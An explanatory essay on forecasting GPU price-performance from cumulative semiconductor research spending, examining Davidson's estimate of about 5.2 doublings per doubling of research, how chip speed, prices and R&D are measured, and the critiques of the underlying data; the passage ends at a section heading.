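# Extrapolating GPU speed gains from research and development effort

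## Why forecast chip progress from research effort instead of dates

For decades, the chips that run AI systems have delivered more and more computation per dollar, while the firms that design and make them have spent more and more on research. Some forecasters of AI progress treat the spending as the cause of the gains. They fit an equation to the two records and use it to estimate how quickly chips would improve if research grew faster than it has, or if AI systems did much of the research. The best-known estimate comes from Tom Davidson, who in 2023, while working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a report on how quickly AI might go from doing a fifth of the world's cognitive work to doing all of it. By his fit, each doubling of cumulative chip research brought roughly 5.2 doublings in computation per dollar.

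### Chips, speed and price

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs many calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens. GPUs are now the main hardware for training AI systems, because training consists mostly of multiplying and adding very long lists of numbers, which suits their design. Their speed is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP without the "per second" is the total number of these operations in a job.

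In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson puts the speed of the A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, at about 10^14 FLOP/s and the size of the largest published training run as of July 2022 at about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. One A100 would need more than 600 years to complete that run. Developers therefore run thousands of chips side by side, and they are limited less by the speed of any one chip than by the amount of computation their budget covers.

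This is why price-performance, or FLOP per dollar (FLOP/$), matters. Davidson puts the rental price of an A100 at $1 an hour, so a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP and the big training run costs about $5.6 million. Doubling price-performance would halve the cost of that run. Statisticians more often start from the purchase price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) divides a GPU's theoretical peak speed by its inflation-adjusted purchase price, which gives FLOP/s per dollar. Multiplying this by the number of seconds the chip will run over its lifetime gives FLOP/$. If that number stays the same from one generation of chips to the next, the two measures grow at the same rate.

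A newer chip can cost more than an older one and still offer more performance per dollar. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost at its launch in 2016. But the GB300 is roughly 200 times as fast, so it delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar.

Growth can be quoted as a continuous rate or as a yearly percentage increase. A quantity that grows at a continuous rate g multiplies by e^(gt) in t years and doubles every 0.69/g years, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. At a continuous rate of 28%, a price-performance of 100 becomes 132 after one year and 201 after two and a half. Most news reports would call this growth of 32% a year. Epoch AI (2026) gives a yearly increase of 49% for AI chip performance per dollar since 2023, which is a continuous rate of 40% and a doubling time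 of about 21 months. Davidson uses continuous rates throughout. They are convenient because when two quantities are multiplied, their continuous growth rates add.

### The calendar and the research budget

The easiest way to forecast price-performance is to measure how long it has taken to double and assume that future doublings will take as long. This kind of forecast, a time trend, depends only on the date. An input-based forecast instead assumes that price-performance doubles each time cumulative research spending grows by a certain proportion.

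Take an invented chip industry. By 2000 it has spent $10 billion on research in total, by 2010 $20 billion, and by 2020 $40 billion, always growing at the same steady rate. A dollar buys 16 times as much computation in 2010 as in 2000, and 16 times as much again in 2020. Sixteenfold is four doublings. A forecaster who looks at the calendar concludes that chips double every two and a half years. Her colleague, who looks at the research accounts, concludes that chips double four times whenever cumulative research doubles. Both rules fit the history exactly. Their forecasts for 2030 depend on what happens to research in the meantime:

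| Research after 2020 | Cumulative research by 2030 | Gain 2020–2030, time trend | Gain 2020–2030, input-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as before | $80 billion | 16-fold | 16-fold |
| Annual spending doubles overnight, then grows as before | $120 billion | 16-fold | 81-fold |
| Annual spending stays at its 2020 level | $68 billion | 16-fold | 8-fold |
| Stops | $40 billion | 16-fold | none |

The bottom row shows that the time trend cannot be literally true, since nobody thinks chips would keep improving if every laboratory closed. But this doesn't prove the colleague's rule. Research grew at a steady rate over those twenty years, so any other quantity that grew steadily, such as electricity use or the number of chips sold, would have fitted just as well. More data of that kind wouldn't help us choose between them.

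The price-performance of chips has grown more slowly in recent decades than in the 1970s and 1980s, and so has cumulative research. Davidson prefers the input-based forecast because it accounts for some of this slowdown, while a fixed doubling time accounts for none. He concedes that it doesn't account for all of it, because growth in cumulative research slowed less than growth in price-performance.

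His rule also implied that chip progress would keep slowing through the 2020s until research surged. Epoch's figure of 40% a year since 2023 seems to count against this, since it is well above the 28% a year that corresponds to a doubling every two and a half years, but I would not call it a refutation.

The Epoch figure covers only AI chips, while Davidson counted research across the whole semiconductor industry. He noted that counting only research on AI chip design might well show research speeding up. The accuracy of a forecast based on research effort depends on which research it counts.

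The rule depends on cumulative research, and a total built up over half a century responds slowly to a change in what the industry adds each year. Davidson expects companies and governments to "wake up" at some point to the economic value of advanced AI, and he guesses that annual spending on chip research would then grow at 17% instead of the recent 4 or 5%. The cumulative total's growth rate would rise slowly from 5%, passing 10% after about eight years, so at first chips would keep doubling about every three years. They would double about every nine months if the total itself grew at 17%. He suspected that the slow response was unrealistic, because spending might jump at once, as in the second row of the table.

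### Where the method came from

The idea has its roots in the economics of research productivity. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split the growth rate of a technology into two terms:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Many models of economic growth assume that research productivity is constant, so a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing at a fixed percentage indefinitely. Bloom and colleagues tested this assumption on several industries. Their main example was Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That is a growth rate of 35% a year, and it had barely changed since 1971, while research effort had risen 18-fold. If productivity had stayed constant, growth would also have risen 18-fold, to 630% a year, and transistor counts would have been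 doubling every six weeks. Because growth barely changed, productivity must have fallen by a factor of 18.

Chips improved steadily under Moore's Law because the industry kept putting more people and money into improving them. A forecaster who extrapolates the trend by date is assuming, usually without saying so, that the industry will keep increasing that effort.

Dividing growth by effort only describes past productivity, and a forecast also needs a rule for how productivity will fall. Davidson took his from what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model, in which research drives progress but each further proportional gain takes more research than the last. In the invented industry above, for example, the first doubling after 2000 took $1.9 billion of research and the fourth took $3.2 billion. Davidson calls the model the best that economists have, by which he means that it is broadly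 consistent with the evidence and free of glaring flaws. That is a weaker claim than saying it is well confirmed. He also took his research spending series from Bloom and colleagues, but compared it with FLOP/$ instead of the transistor counts they had used.

He wanted it to repair an earlier forecast. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, drafted a report now generally known as Bio Anchors. She used the human brain as a guide to how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy, then asked when somebody could afford that much. The answer depended on three trends, which Epoch AI lists as better algorithms, cheaper computation and a growing willingness to spend. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. An early reader objected, in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, that she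 had extended this trend for fifty years and that slower progress was more likely. Over fifty years, the price would halve twenty times, a millionfold fall.

Davidson kept the three trends but made two major changes, which he describes in a post about the report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Hardware and algorithms now improve in response to research spending, and AI systems gradually take over tasks in that research. The second change depends on the first, because a forecast based only on dates would be the same with or without a million AI researchers.

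The three trends meet in a quantity that Davidson calls effective compute:

effective compute = software × FLOP/$ × dollars spent

Software here means the efficiency of the training algorithms. If better algorithms let one FLOP in 2025 do the work of ten in 2020, software has improved tenfold. If software and FLOP/$ both double in two and a half years, as Bio Anchors assumed, the same budget then buys four times the effective compute, and a tripled budget buys twelve times. Davidson's simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, recalculates software, FLOP/$ and budget at each step, uses the result to calculate what share of tasks AI can automate, and feeds the automated work back into research. In its median run, AI takes about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%.

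Hardware is one of three factors in the growth of effective compute, and lately it has contributed the smaller part. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts with Epoch's estimates and finds that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, where both had expected 3.6-fold. FLOP/$ doubling every two and a half years accounts for a factor of only 1.3 a year. Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year against a forecast of 30%. Both forecasters were close on FLOP/$, which is evidence of good judgement about hardware but doesn't show whose method is better. Over so few years, and without an assumed surge in research, a fixed doubling time and Davidson's rule give nearly the same answer.

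The case for the method therefore depends on whether past research effort predicts past gains in price-performance, and whether AI labour can go into the same equation as human labour. The first can be tested against historical evidence, and the answer depends on how one measures the chips, how one counts the research, and whether the two have sped up and slowed down together. There is much less historical evidence on the second, because people did nearly all the research in the record. Research spending also covered equipment and materials as well as salaries, and an AI system that does an engineer's work supplies only the engineer's part. Someone could accept every number in Davidson's historical fit and still doubt that a million AI researchers would improve chips as much as a million human researchers would.

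## How GPU speed gains are measured

Davidson's estimate of 5.2 depends heavily on how one measures chips, and researchers have measured them in very different ways. If FLOP/$ had doubled twice as often on the same research, his estimate would have been 10.4. In 2022 Epoch AI listed earlier estimates of how long GPU price-performance takes to double, ranging from 1.5 to 4.4 years. Three of them came from a 2019 analysis by Bergal, who got 4.4, 3.0 or 1.8 years depending on the kind of arithmetic the chips were doing.

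### Which chips to count

To get a more reliable estimate, Epoch AI combined two existing lists into a dataset of 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. It left out older models, which predate general-purpose computing on GPUs and mostly have no speed listed on their data sheets. Epoch divided each GPU's peak speed by its price and fitted an exponential trend. FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. That is a continuous growth rate of 28% a year, very close to what Cotra had assumed in Bio Anchors.

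Within the same data, price-performance doubled every 2.95 years among the 57 GPUs that had the best price-performance of their month, and every 2.07 years among the 26 that researchers had used to train well-known machine-learning models. Epoch AI distrusted the second figure, although it seems the more relevant one for AI. The older GPUs in that group had middling price-performance, while the newer ones were among the best value on the market. Part of the growth therefore probably came from laboratories spending more to get better GPUs, rather than from chip research. The group was also small, and its interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years includes the 2.46 years found for the full dataset. Epoch AI settled on a doubling time of 2.5 years.

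In a list of 470 models, a card that hardly anyone bought counts as much as a best-seller. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by studying only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, which hold over 90% of their market. It covers 102 of them, from 2007 to 2025. In the table, "16-bit" and "32-bit" are the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number, and memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can move data to and from its memory.

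| Measure, all 102 GPUs | Continuous growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 48% | 1.4 years |
| 32-bit speed | 41% | 1.7 years |
| Memory capacity | 21% | 3.3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 20% | 3.4 years |
| Price at release | 14% | 5 years |
| Power consumption | 4.5% | 15 years |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 34% | 2.0 years |
| 32-bit speed per dollar | 27% | 2.5 years |

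The last two rows follow from the others, because continuous growth rates subtract when you divide one quantity by another. For 16-bit arithmetic, speed grew at 48% and price at 14%, so speed per dollar grew at 34%. Del Sozzo and colleagues also looked at the fastest card of each year. Its speed grew at 52% and its price at 20%, so its speed per dollar grew slightly more slowly than that of the range as a whole.

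GPUs' power use has risen much more slowly than their price, so speed per watt has improved faster than speed per dollar. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, estimates that speed per watt has grown at a continuous rate of 34% a year across several makers' chips, doubling every two years. Speed per watt matters most to a developer who has money but can't get more electricity. Davidson's simulated developers have a budget in dollars, so he needs speed per dollar.

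### Which price to use

Nvidia doesn't usually publish prices for its most powerful cards, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues found release prices for only 68 of their 102 GPUs. They didn't adjust those prices for inflation, so part of the 14% is inflation, and FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar grew somewhat faster than in their figures. Epoch AI takes release prices for its database of AI chips from news coverage and price archives where it can find them.

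The price can also include more than the card. Because a GPU needs a server to run, Epoch AI has divided the cost of an Nvidia server with eight GPUs by eight. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) reports a continuous growth rate of 26% a year. Our World in Data counts only the card and leaves out electricity and cooling. These choices affect the level of FLOP/$ more than its growth, because a cost that stays a constant share of the total doesn't affect the growth rate.

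The weighting of the chips has more effect. All the estimates above weight each chip model equally. Epoch AI's 2026 series instead adds up the speed of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and divides by what buyers spent on them. Across 24 chips from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, this measure of speed per dollar grew 49% a year. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66%, which corresponds to a doubling time between 1.4 and 2.3 years.

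The interval is wide partly because growth was uneven. Price-performance rose at about 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers were spending mainly on Nvidia's H100. It then roughly doubled within a year as they moved to the next generation, Blackwell. Because the data include only one change of generation, the estimate depends on the fitting method. Comparing only the first quarter with the last gives a continuous rate of about 33%, while the fitted trend gives 40%.

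Some of that growth did not come from better chips. Epoch AI prices the H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After inflation, a dollar bought 25% more performance from the same chip at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023. Export controls also affected the figures. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within American limits on sales to China, and it offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Buyers spent $3.4 billion on it in the third quarter of 2024, and without those sales the quarter's average price-performance would have been about 8% higher. The H20 had dropped out of the figures by the last quarter of 2025, which shows up in the series as an improvement.

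Profit margins are harder to deal with. Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's margin. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch prices those chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. Measured this way, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, while Nvidia's newer GB300 offers 2.3 times. The gap would probably be smaller for an outside customer, since Google would want a margin as well.

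Margins also change over time. Suppose a GPU costs $5,000 to make and sells for $25,000. If a competitor forced the price down to $12,500, FLOP/$ would double even though the GPU had not improved, and a forecaster who explains FLOP/$ by research would wrongly attribute the gain to research. A margin can shrink only so far, so this effect is small over fifty years, but it can be large over three, which is one reason not to refit Davidson's equation to 2023–2025 alone.

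### Peak speed and the memory lag

Every speed given so far is a theoretical peak from a specification sheet, calculated as if all the arithmetic circuits were always busy. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Nvidia also calculates it at the "boost clock", a clock speed the chip can sustain only briefly before it gets too hot. Large training runs often achieve between a third and a half of the peak.

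If that fraction stayed the same, it wouldn't affect the growth rate. But memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. A GPU keeps most of its data in separate memory chips and has to fetch the numbers before it can multiply them. The Tesla C870 of 2007, the oldest card in the dataset of Del Sozzo and colleagues, could perform about 4.5 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte. The best recent cards can perform up to 300. To keep such a card busy, a program must use each byte about 65 times as often as it would on the C870. Multiplying large matrices reuses numbers heavily, so training suffers less than other AI work, but a program that can't reuse its data is limited by how fast the memory can supply it.

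For a program limited by memory bandwidth, the right measure would be memory bandwidth per dollar. By Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures, it grew at a continuous rate of 7.5% a year, doubling about every nine years. Using it to measure the output of chip research would give returns less than a quarter as high as using 16-bit speed per dollar. Since 2016 Nvidia has fitted many of its data-centre GPUs with a much faster kind of memory, but those cards also cost more. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found a similar lag among 47 AI chips, whose speed doubled every 2.3 years while their memory capacity and bandwidth doubled every four.

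### Shorter numbers and specialised circuits

A chip stores each number as a string of binary digits, or bits. More bits make the number more precise, but they take more storage and circuitry. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed. Neural networks tolerate imprecise numbers well, so developers have moved from 32 bits to 16 and then 8, and Nvidia's latest chips also handle 4.

In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that only multiply and add small grids of numbers. An ordinary core performs one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, while a first-generation tensor core performed 64 of each. Epoch AI estimates that 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores is on average 11 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

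Because of these changes, the same two chips can show very different growth rates. The table again compares the P100 of 2016 with the GB300 of 2025, which differ 5.5-fold in price, and assumes nine years between them. The P100 does about 1.06 × 10^13 ordinary 32-bit operations a second, and Epoch AI lists 8 × 10^13 for the processor in the GB300. Epoch's 2026 series instead multiplies the operations per second by the number of bits in each number, which the table calls bit-adjusted speed. Under this measure, a chip gets no credit for doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

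| Measure | Gain, P100 to GB300 | Continuous growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit speed | 7.5-fold | 22% | 3.1 years |
| Ordinary 32-bit speed per dollar | 1.4-fold | 3.5% | 20 years |
| Bit-adjusted speed | 200-fold | 59% | 1.2 years |
| Bit-adjusted speed per dollar | 37-fold | 40% | 1.7 years |

Nine years of research made Nvidia's GPUs barely better value according to the second row, but 37 times better value according to the fourth. Both figures are correct, but developers now train AI systems on tensor cores, so the fourth row is much closer to what they are paying for. Epoch's 2022 study and the Our World in Data chart both use 32-bit speed.

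Tensor cores also explain most of a disagreement about the trend in 16-bit speed. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, gives a continuous growth rate of 31% a year, against the 48% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found. The two analyses cover different chips and treat tensor cores differently. Rahman fits separate trends to ordinary circuits and tensor cores, so the tenfold jump between them doesn't raise either slope, whereas Del Sozzo and colleagues fit a single trend through both. Spread over eighteen years, a tenfold jump adds about 13 percentage points to the annual rate, which accounts for most of the 17-point gap.

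They defend the single trend by arguing that designers must trade one kind of circuit for the other because both take up space on the chip. This seems to me a good reason to use a single trend to describe the past, but forecasters who extend it are assuming that advances as good as the tensor core will keep coming.

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, estimated the contribution of such steps in Hot Chips' *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). Over ten years, Nvidia's best chip had become a thousand times faster at running AI models. He attributed a factor of about 16 to shorter numbers and 12.5 to more complex instructions, including those for tensor cores. Smaller transistors and other manufacturing improvements contributed only 2.5. The remaining factor of two came from sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip half the multiplications if at least two in every four numbers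 are zero. As continuous rates, these are 28%, 25%, 9% and 7% a year, which add up to 69%.

Dally compared single chips and ignored their price. He also had some reason to stress the work of Nvidia's designers over that of the companies that manufacture its chips. Rahman gives more credit to manufacturing and to the growing number of transistors, which designers need to add specialised circuits. But even if Dally's factor for manufacturing is several times too low, a large part of the thousandfold gain came from changes that engineers can't repeat indefinitely. The width of a 4-bit number can be halved only twice more. Complex instructions save the overhead of issuing many simple ones, but they can save little more once that overhead is small.

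In Davidson's equation, a doubling of FLOP/$ from shorter numbers counts the same as a doubling from smaller transistors. The fit therefore implicitly assumes that research will keep finding new sources of improvement to replace the old ones, as it has so far. According to a summary of Dally's lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), the gain had reached 5,000-fold over twelve years, about the same pace as before. The additional gain came partly from 4-bit numbers and partly from joining several pieces of silicon in one package, which raises speed per chip more than speed per dollar.

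In NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post about the 2023 talk, Dally was confident that the gains would continue, partly from even simpler number formats and more sparsity. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that growth will continue at the rates they measured, because they see shorter numbers and chips made of several pieces as short-term solutions that may soon bring diminishing returns.

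## How research spending on chips is measured

The other half of Davidson's calculation is a record of research spending since 1970. Companies publish their total research budgets but seldom report how much goes to chips, so Davidson used the estimate that Bloom and colleagues made for their study of Moore's Law.

### Company accounts and patents

Bloom and colleagues collected the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip factory equipment worldwide. They included once-large firms such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor because leaving them out would make early research look too small and its growth too fast. Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

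Many of these firms also made other things. Toshiba, for example, sold laptops and televisions, and much of its research had nothing to do with transistors. Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate the share of each firm's research that went into semiconductors. Patent offices label each patent with subject codes, and H01L covers semiconductor devices and how to make them. If 30% of a firm's recent American patents had this code, they counted 30% of its research budget.

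For conglomerates such as Toshiba and IBM, the "broad" series multiplies research spending by the share of the firm's patents labelled H01L. It counts all research spending by chip companies such as Intel. The "narrow" series makes the adjustment for every firm. The share of Intel's patents labelled H01L fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010, so the narrow series counts $75 of every $100 that Intel spent on research in 1970 and $8 of every $100 in 2010. Some versions also halve the figures for conglomerates and for newer firms that make mainly memory chips or chips for cars and televisions.

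| Series | Rise in yearly research effort, 1971–2014 | Continuous growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% |
| Narrow, conglomerates halved | 11-fold | 5.6% |
| Broad, conglomerates halved | 26-fold | 7.6% |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% |
| Intel and AMD only, narrow | 352-fold | 13.6% |

The baseline seems to be the broad series without the halving. Its growth rate of 6.8% a year equals the yearly fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues report, because they treat chip density as growing at a constant rate. They kept the headline figure of more than 18-fold in the version they published in 2020.

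Halving the conglomerates' research spending makes the measured total grow faster, presumably because firms like IBM and RCA did a larger share of the world's chip research in the 1970s than later. The last two rows don't show how research grew across the industry, because Intel was only three years old in 1971, and a list of firms that later succeeded leaves out the research others were doing when those firms were small.

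Davidson chose the narrow series, including the equipment makers. That series suits explaining how many transistors fit on a chip, but he was explaining FLOP/$. Patents on how a processor organises its calculations mostly have other codes, and Dally attributes most of Nvidia's thousandfold gain to shorter numbers and more complex instructions. The narrow series therefore probably misses much of the research that made GPUs faster. If that research grew more quickly than research on transistors, as Intel's patents suggest, Davidson's r is too high.

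It is unclear whether the data include Nvidia. The blog Nintil, which re-analysed the data, asks where Nvidia is, while another group of critics lists it among the firms. Either way, the narrow series would give Nvidia little weight, because it designs chips and pays other companies to make them.

### Wages or prices

A research dollar bought much more in 1971 than in 2014, and there are two common ways to correct for this. Davidson divided spending by consumer prices, which gives real dollars. Bloom and colleagues divided it by the average income of American men with a university degree. The result is the number of graduates the research budget could have paid for, which they call the effective number of researchers.

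They chose wages because they wanted to know whether a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing at a fixed rate. Graduates' incomes usually rise faster than prices. According to Nintil, the average rose from $48,450 in 1995 to $92,898 in 2015, while prices rose by 55.5%. A laboratory that employed a thousand engineers at the average wage throughout would have spent 23% more in real dollars at the end than at the start, so its research would appear to have grown even though the number of researchers had not changed.

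Research budgets also cover equipment and materials, whose prices don't follow wages. Bloom and colleagues argue that dividing spending by wages is still right in a standard growth model where laboratories buy both. They repeated their calculations with GDP per person in place of wages and got similar results.

Nintil tried both corrections on a small group made up of the equipment makers and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for Nvidia and many others. The group's research spending rose 15.6-fold between 1995 and 2015. Dividing by wage growth reduces this to 8.1-fold. Prices rose by 55.5%, so dividing by price growth, a factor of 1.555, gives tenfold. Nintil mistakenly divided by 1.8, reported 8.3-fold, and concluded that the choice of correction hardly matters. With the correct figure, spending in real dollars grew about one percentage point a year faster than the number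 of effective researchers, which is a modest but not trivial difference for a series that grows at around 5%.

### Objections to the chip data

In 2021 Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, argued that the 18-fold figure is fragile. They reduced it to one half in four steps:

1. Count only semiconductor research. This cuts the rise from 18-fold to 8-fold, and is the narrow series that Bloom and colleagues had already calculated.
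2. Suppose that half of the remaining research in 2014 was about solar cells, sensors and other devices that have nothing to do with packing transistors more densely. The rise is now 4-fold.
3. Suppose that the ablest engineers left for software, so that the typical chip researcher slipped from the 99.75th percentile of ability to the 99.25th and had a quarter as many ideas. Effective research has now not risen at all.
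4. Suppose that ageing, bureaucratic companies got half as much out of each researcher. Effective research has now halved, and progress has become twice as easy.

Guzey and colleagues present this as a hypothetical exercise and say they find it implausible that the research needed to double density stayed constant. Their essay includes a reply from Bloom and his co-authors, who ask whether anyone really believes that the effective number of researchers of constant quality working on Moore's Law was the same in 1975 and 2005. The reply doesn't go through the four steps. Neither side believes that research effort stood still, so they disagree about how much it grew.

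Davidson's series already includes the first step. The second is a reasonable guess, because H01L covers solar cells and sensors. Halving the 2014 figure would lower the growth of the narrow series from 4.8% to 3.2% a year, which would raise r.

The third step is much weaker. The fourfold loss comes from studies of mathematically gifted American teenagers. Those in the top quarter of a percent were later 6 to 18 times as likely to earn a patent, a science doctorate or a scientific publication as those who only just made the top one percent. Guzey and colleagues don't show that chip companies' staff slipped by half a percentile. Bloom and colleagues assume that wages reflect ability, so a firm that hires weaker researchers pays them less and the series gives them less weight. Guzey and colleagues rightly answer that pay varies much less than ability does. In 1976 Hewlett-Packard paid Steve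 Wozniak, who would soon co-found Apple, $25,000 a year, only 1.22 times the average for a male graduate. Research budgets would therefore change little if chip companies did lose their best people.

The fourth step has little to do with how much research the industry did. If large companies waste more of their researchers' time than small ones do, a forecaster who expects large companies to do future research should leave that waste in the data.

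Guzey and colleagues also object to how Bloom and colleagues define an idea. Research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors, but rose about 64,000-fold if each adds a fixed number of transistors. The reply concedes that ideas have no natural unit, which is why the original paper studied exponential growth. The objection has little force against Davidson, who compares the growth of research with the growth of FLOP/$ and so doesn't need to count ideas.

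Nintil raised a different worry, that Intel might have become bad at research. Intel's research budget, by far the largest in the data, rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while AMD's rose 2.4-fold. After that, AMD's processors improved much faster than Intel's. If Intel wasted its money, the industry's spending overstates its research effort.

But when Nintil left Intel out and kept only TSMC and the equipment makers, effective research still rose 8.1-fold in twenty years. The narrow series took 43 years to rise 8-fold, so this group's research grew much faster, at 10.5% a year against 4.8%, although Nintil treats the two as a match. Some of the group's growth is also research that moved from one company to another, because TSMC, one of the industry's winners, now makes chips for companies like AMD that used to make their own.

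### From yearly spending to a running total

Bloom and colleagues compare each year's progress with that year's research, while Davidson compares progress with the total of all research so far, reasoning that today's engineers build on everything their predecessors found out. For this total, he extended the Bloom series beyond 2015 by assuming that spending kept growing at its recent rate, converted each year's spending into real dollars, and added up the results.

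His estimate of 5.2 covers 2006 to 2022 and uses assumed research figures for the last seven years. Each year's spending is only about 5% of the total, so a 20% error in one year would change the total by only 1%.

The total's slow response to faster spending follows from the formula for its growth rate:

growth rate of cumulative research = this year's research ÷ all research so far

When cumulative research spending is growing at 5% a year, it equals twenty years of spending at the current level. If annual spending then grew at 17%, Davidson's guess for the years after the "wake up", the cumulative total's growth rate would rise gradually as the new, larger budgets came to outweigh the old ones. It would take about 17 years to reach 15%. If annual spending instead doubled overnight, the total's growth rate would immediately double from 5% to 10%.

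The cumulative total also lags when growth in annual spending slows. Annual spending in real dollars grew about 10% a year in the early decades and about 4% a year between 2000 and 2020. The cumulative total grew 8.5% a year from 1970 to 2008 and still grew 5.4% a year from 2008 to 2018.

A running total of research spending that begins in 1970 also needs an estimate of earlier spending, since engineers at Bell Labs built the first transistor in 1947. A common solution is to assume that spending had always grown at a steady rate. If it was $1 billion in 1970 and had always grown at 10% a year, the total by then was $10 billion, and it keeps growing at 10% for as long as spending does. If the total started from zero instead, it would grow at 16.8% a year between 1975 and 1985, but at 10.1% between 2010 and 2020, which is almost exactly right. The starting total can therefore distort an estimate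 of r that goes back to 1970, but it has little effect on one that starts in 2006.

### How much of the research to count

Davidson's model measures current spending by the research budget of the whole semiconductor industry, about $80 billion in 2022. He also considers a narrower count and a broader one. The narrower count includes only research on designing chips specifically for AI, which probably came to a few billion dollars a year when he wrote. The broader count includes all research on computing and electronics, which came to about $400 billion, or a fifth of the world's research spending. It could also include materials science, on the grounds that chips depend on it in the long run.

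He suggests that the small count matters more over a few years, when designers can still adapt existing manufacturing methods to AI, and that the large count matters more over decades, when progress may require an entirely new way of computing. His model uses the middle count throughout, so he thinks it may underestimate progress in the short term and overestimate it in the long term.

The choice of measure also determines how long research spending can keep growing. In the model, growth stops when spending on chip research reaches 3% of the world's economic output, about $2.5 trillion. At 17% growth a year, spending reaches that limit in 21 years if it starts at $70 billion, 11 years if it starts at $400 billion, and more than 35 years if it starts at $5 billion.

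Research that the spending measure leaves out can still improve chips. Bloom and colleagues point out that a discovery in materials science would appear in their figures as higher productivity of chip research, so it can't explain the decline they find. The omission is more of a problem for Davidson, because his r counts gains that began elsewhere as returns to chip research.

The industry's spending has grown faster since 2021 than he expected, though by how much is uncertain. Three news reports give estimates from IC Insights, a market research firm. Evertiq's *Industry R&D spending to rise 4% after 2020 record* gives $68.4 billion for 2020 and a forecast of $71.4 billion for 2021. A year later, Evertiq's *Semiconductor R&D spending to rise 9% after record in 2021* gives $71.4 billion as the actual figure for 2021, but also reports a 13% rise that year. A 13% rise from $68.4 billion would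 be about $77 billion, so the later report may have repeated the old forecast by mistake. I-Connect007's *Semiconductor R&D Spending to Rise 9% After Hitting Record in 2021* puts Intel's research spending at $15.2 billion, or about 19% of the industry's, which implies an even higher total of about $80 billion.

The figures for 2023 agree more closely. TechInsights' *Americas' Chip Suppliers Continue to Dominate R&D Spending* puts Intel's R&D spending at $16.0 billion, or 16% of the industry total, which implies a total of $100 billion. DIGITIMES, also using TechInsights data, reports that Taiwanese companies spent $14.2 billion, or 14.4% of the total, which implies $99 billion. In 2021, IC Insights expected industry R&D spending to reach only $89.3 billion by 2025.

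TechSpot reports that the twenty largest companies spent nearly $99 billion in 2024, 17% more than the year before. The 2023 figure covers the whole industry, so comparing the two totals directly would hide this growth. If the smaller companies' budgets also grew by 17%, the industry spent about $115 billion in 2024. On that estimate, spending grew at a continuous rate of 12% to 16% a year from 2021 to 2024, depending on which 2021 figure is right. American inflation was about 5% a year over that period, so real growth was roughly 7% to 11% a year. Davidson had expected about 5% before the "wake up" and 17% after it. Because of the lag, three years of growth at 7% to 11% would raise the growth rate of cumulative research only from 5% to between 5.3% and 5.9%.

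Research spending grows at very different rates at different companies. According to TechSpot, TSMC's rose 8.8% to $6.36 billion in 2024, while Nvidia's rose 47% to $12.5 billion. Between 2016 and 2021, ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest patterns on chips, increased its research spending by 17% a year, and Nvidia by 19%.

These figures support Davidson's suspicion that research on AI chips has been speeding up. Over the longer period from 2005 to 2021, Nvidia's research spending grew by 14% a year. If all spending on AI chip design research had grown at that rate for long enough, cumulative spending would also have grown by 14% a year, and the 28% growth in GPU price-performance would imply an r of about 2 instead of 5.2. But Nvidia spends part of its budget on software and networking, and its budget has probably grown faster than spending on AI chip research as a whole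 because it is the most successful company in its field. Intel's budget likewise grew faster than the chip industry's after 1971.

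## The equation that links research to chip speed, fitted to history

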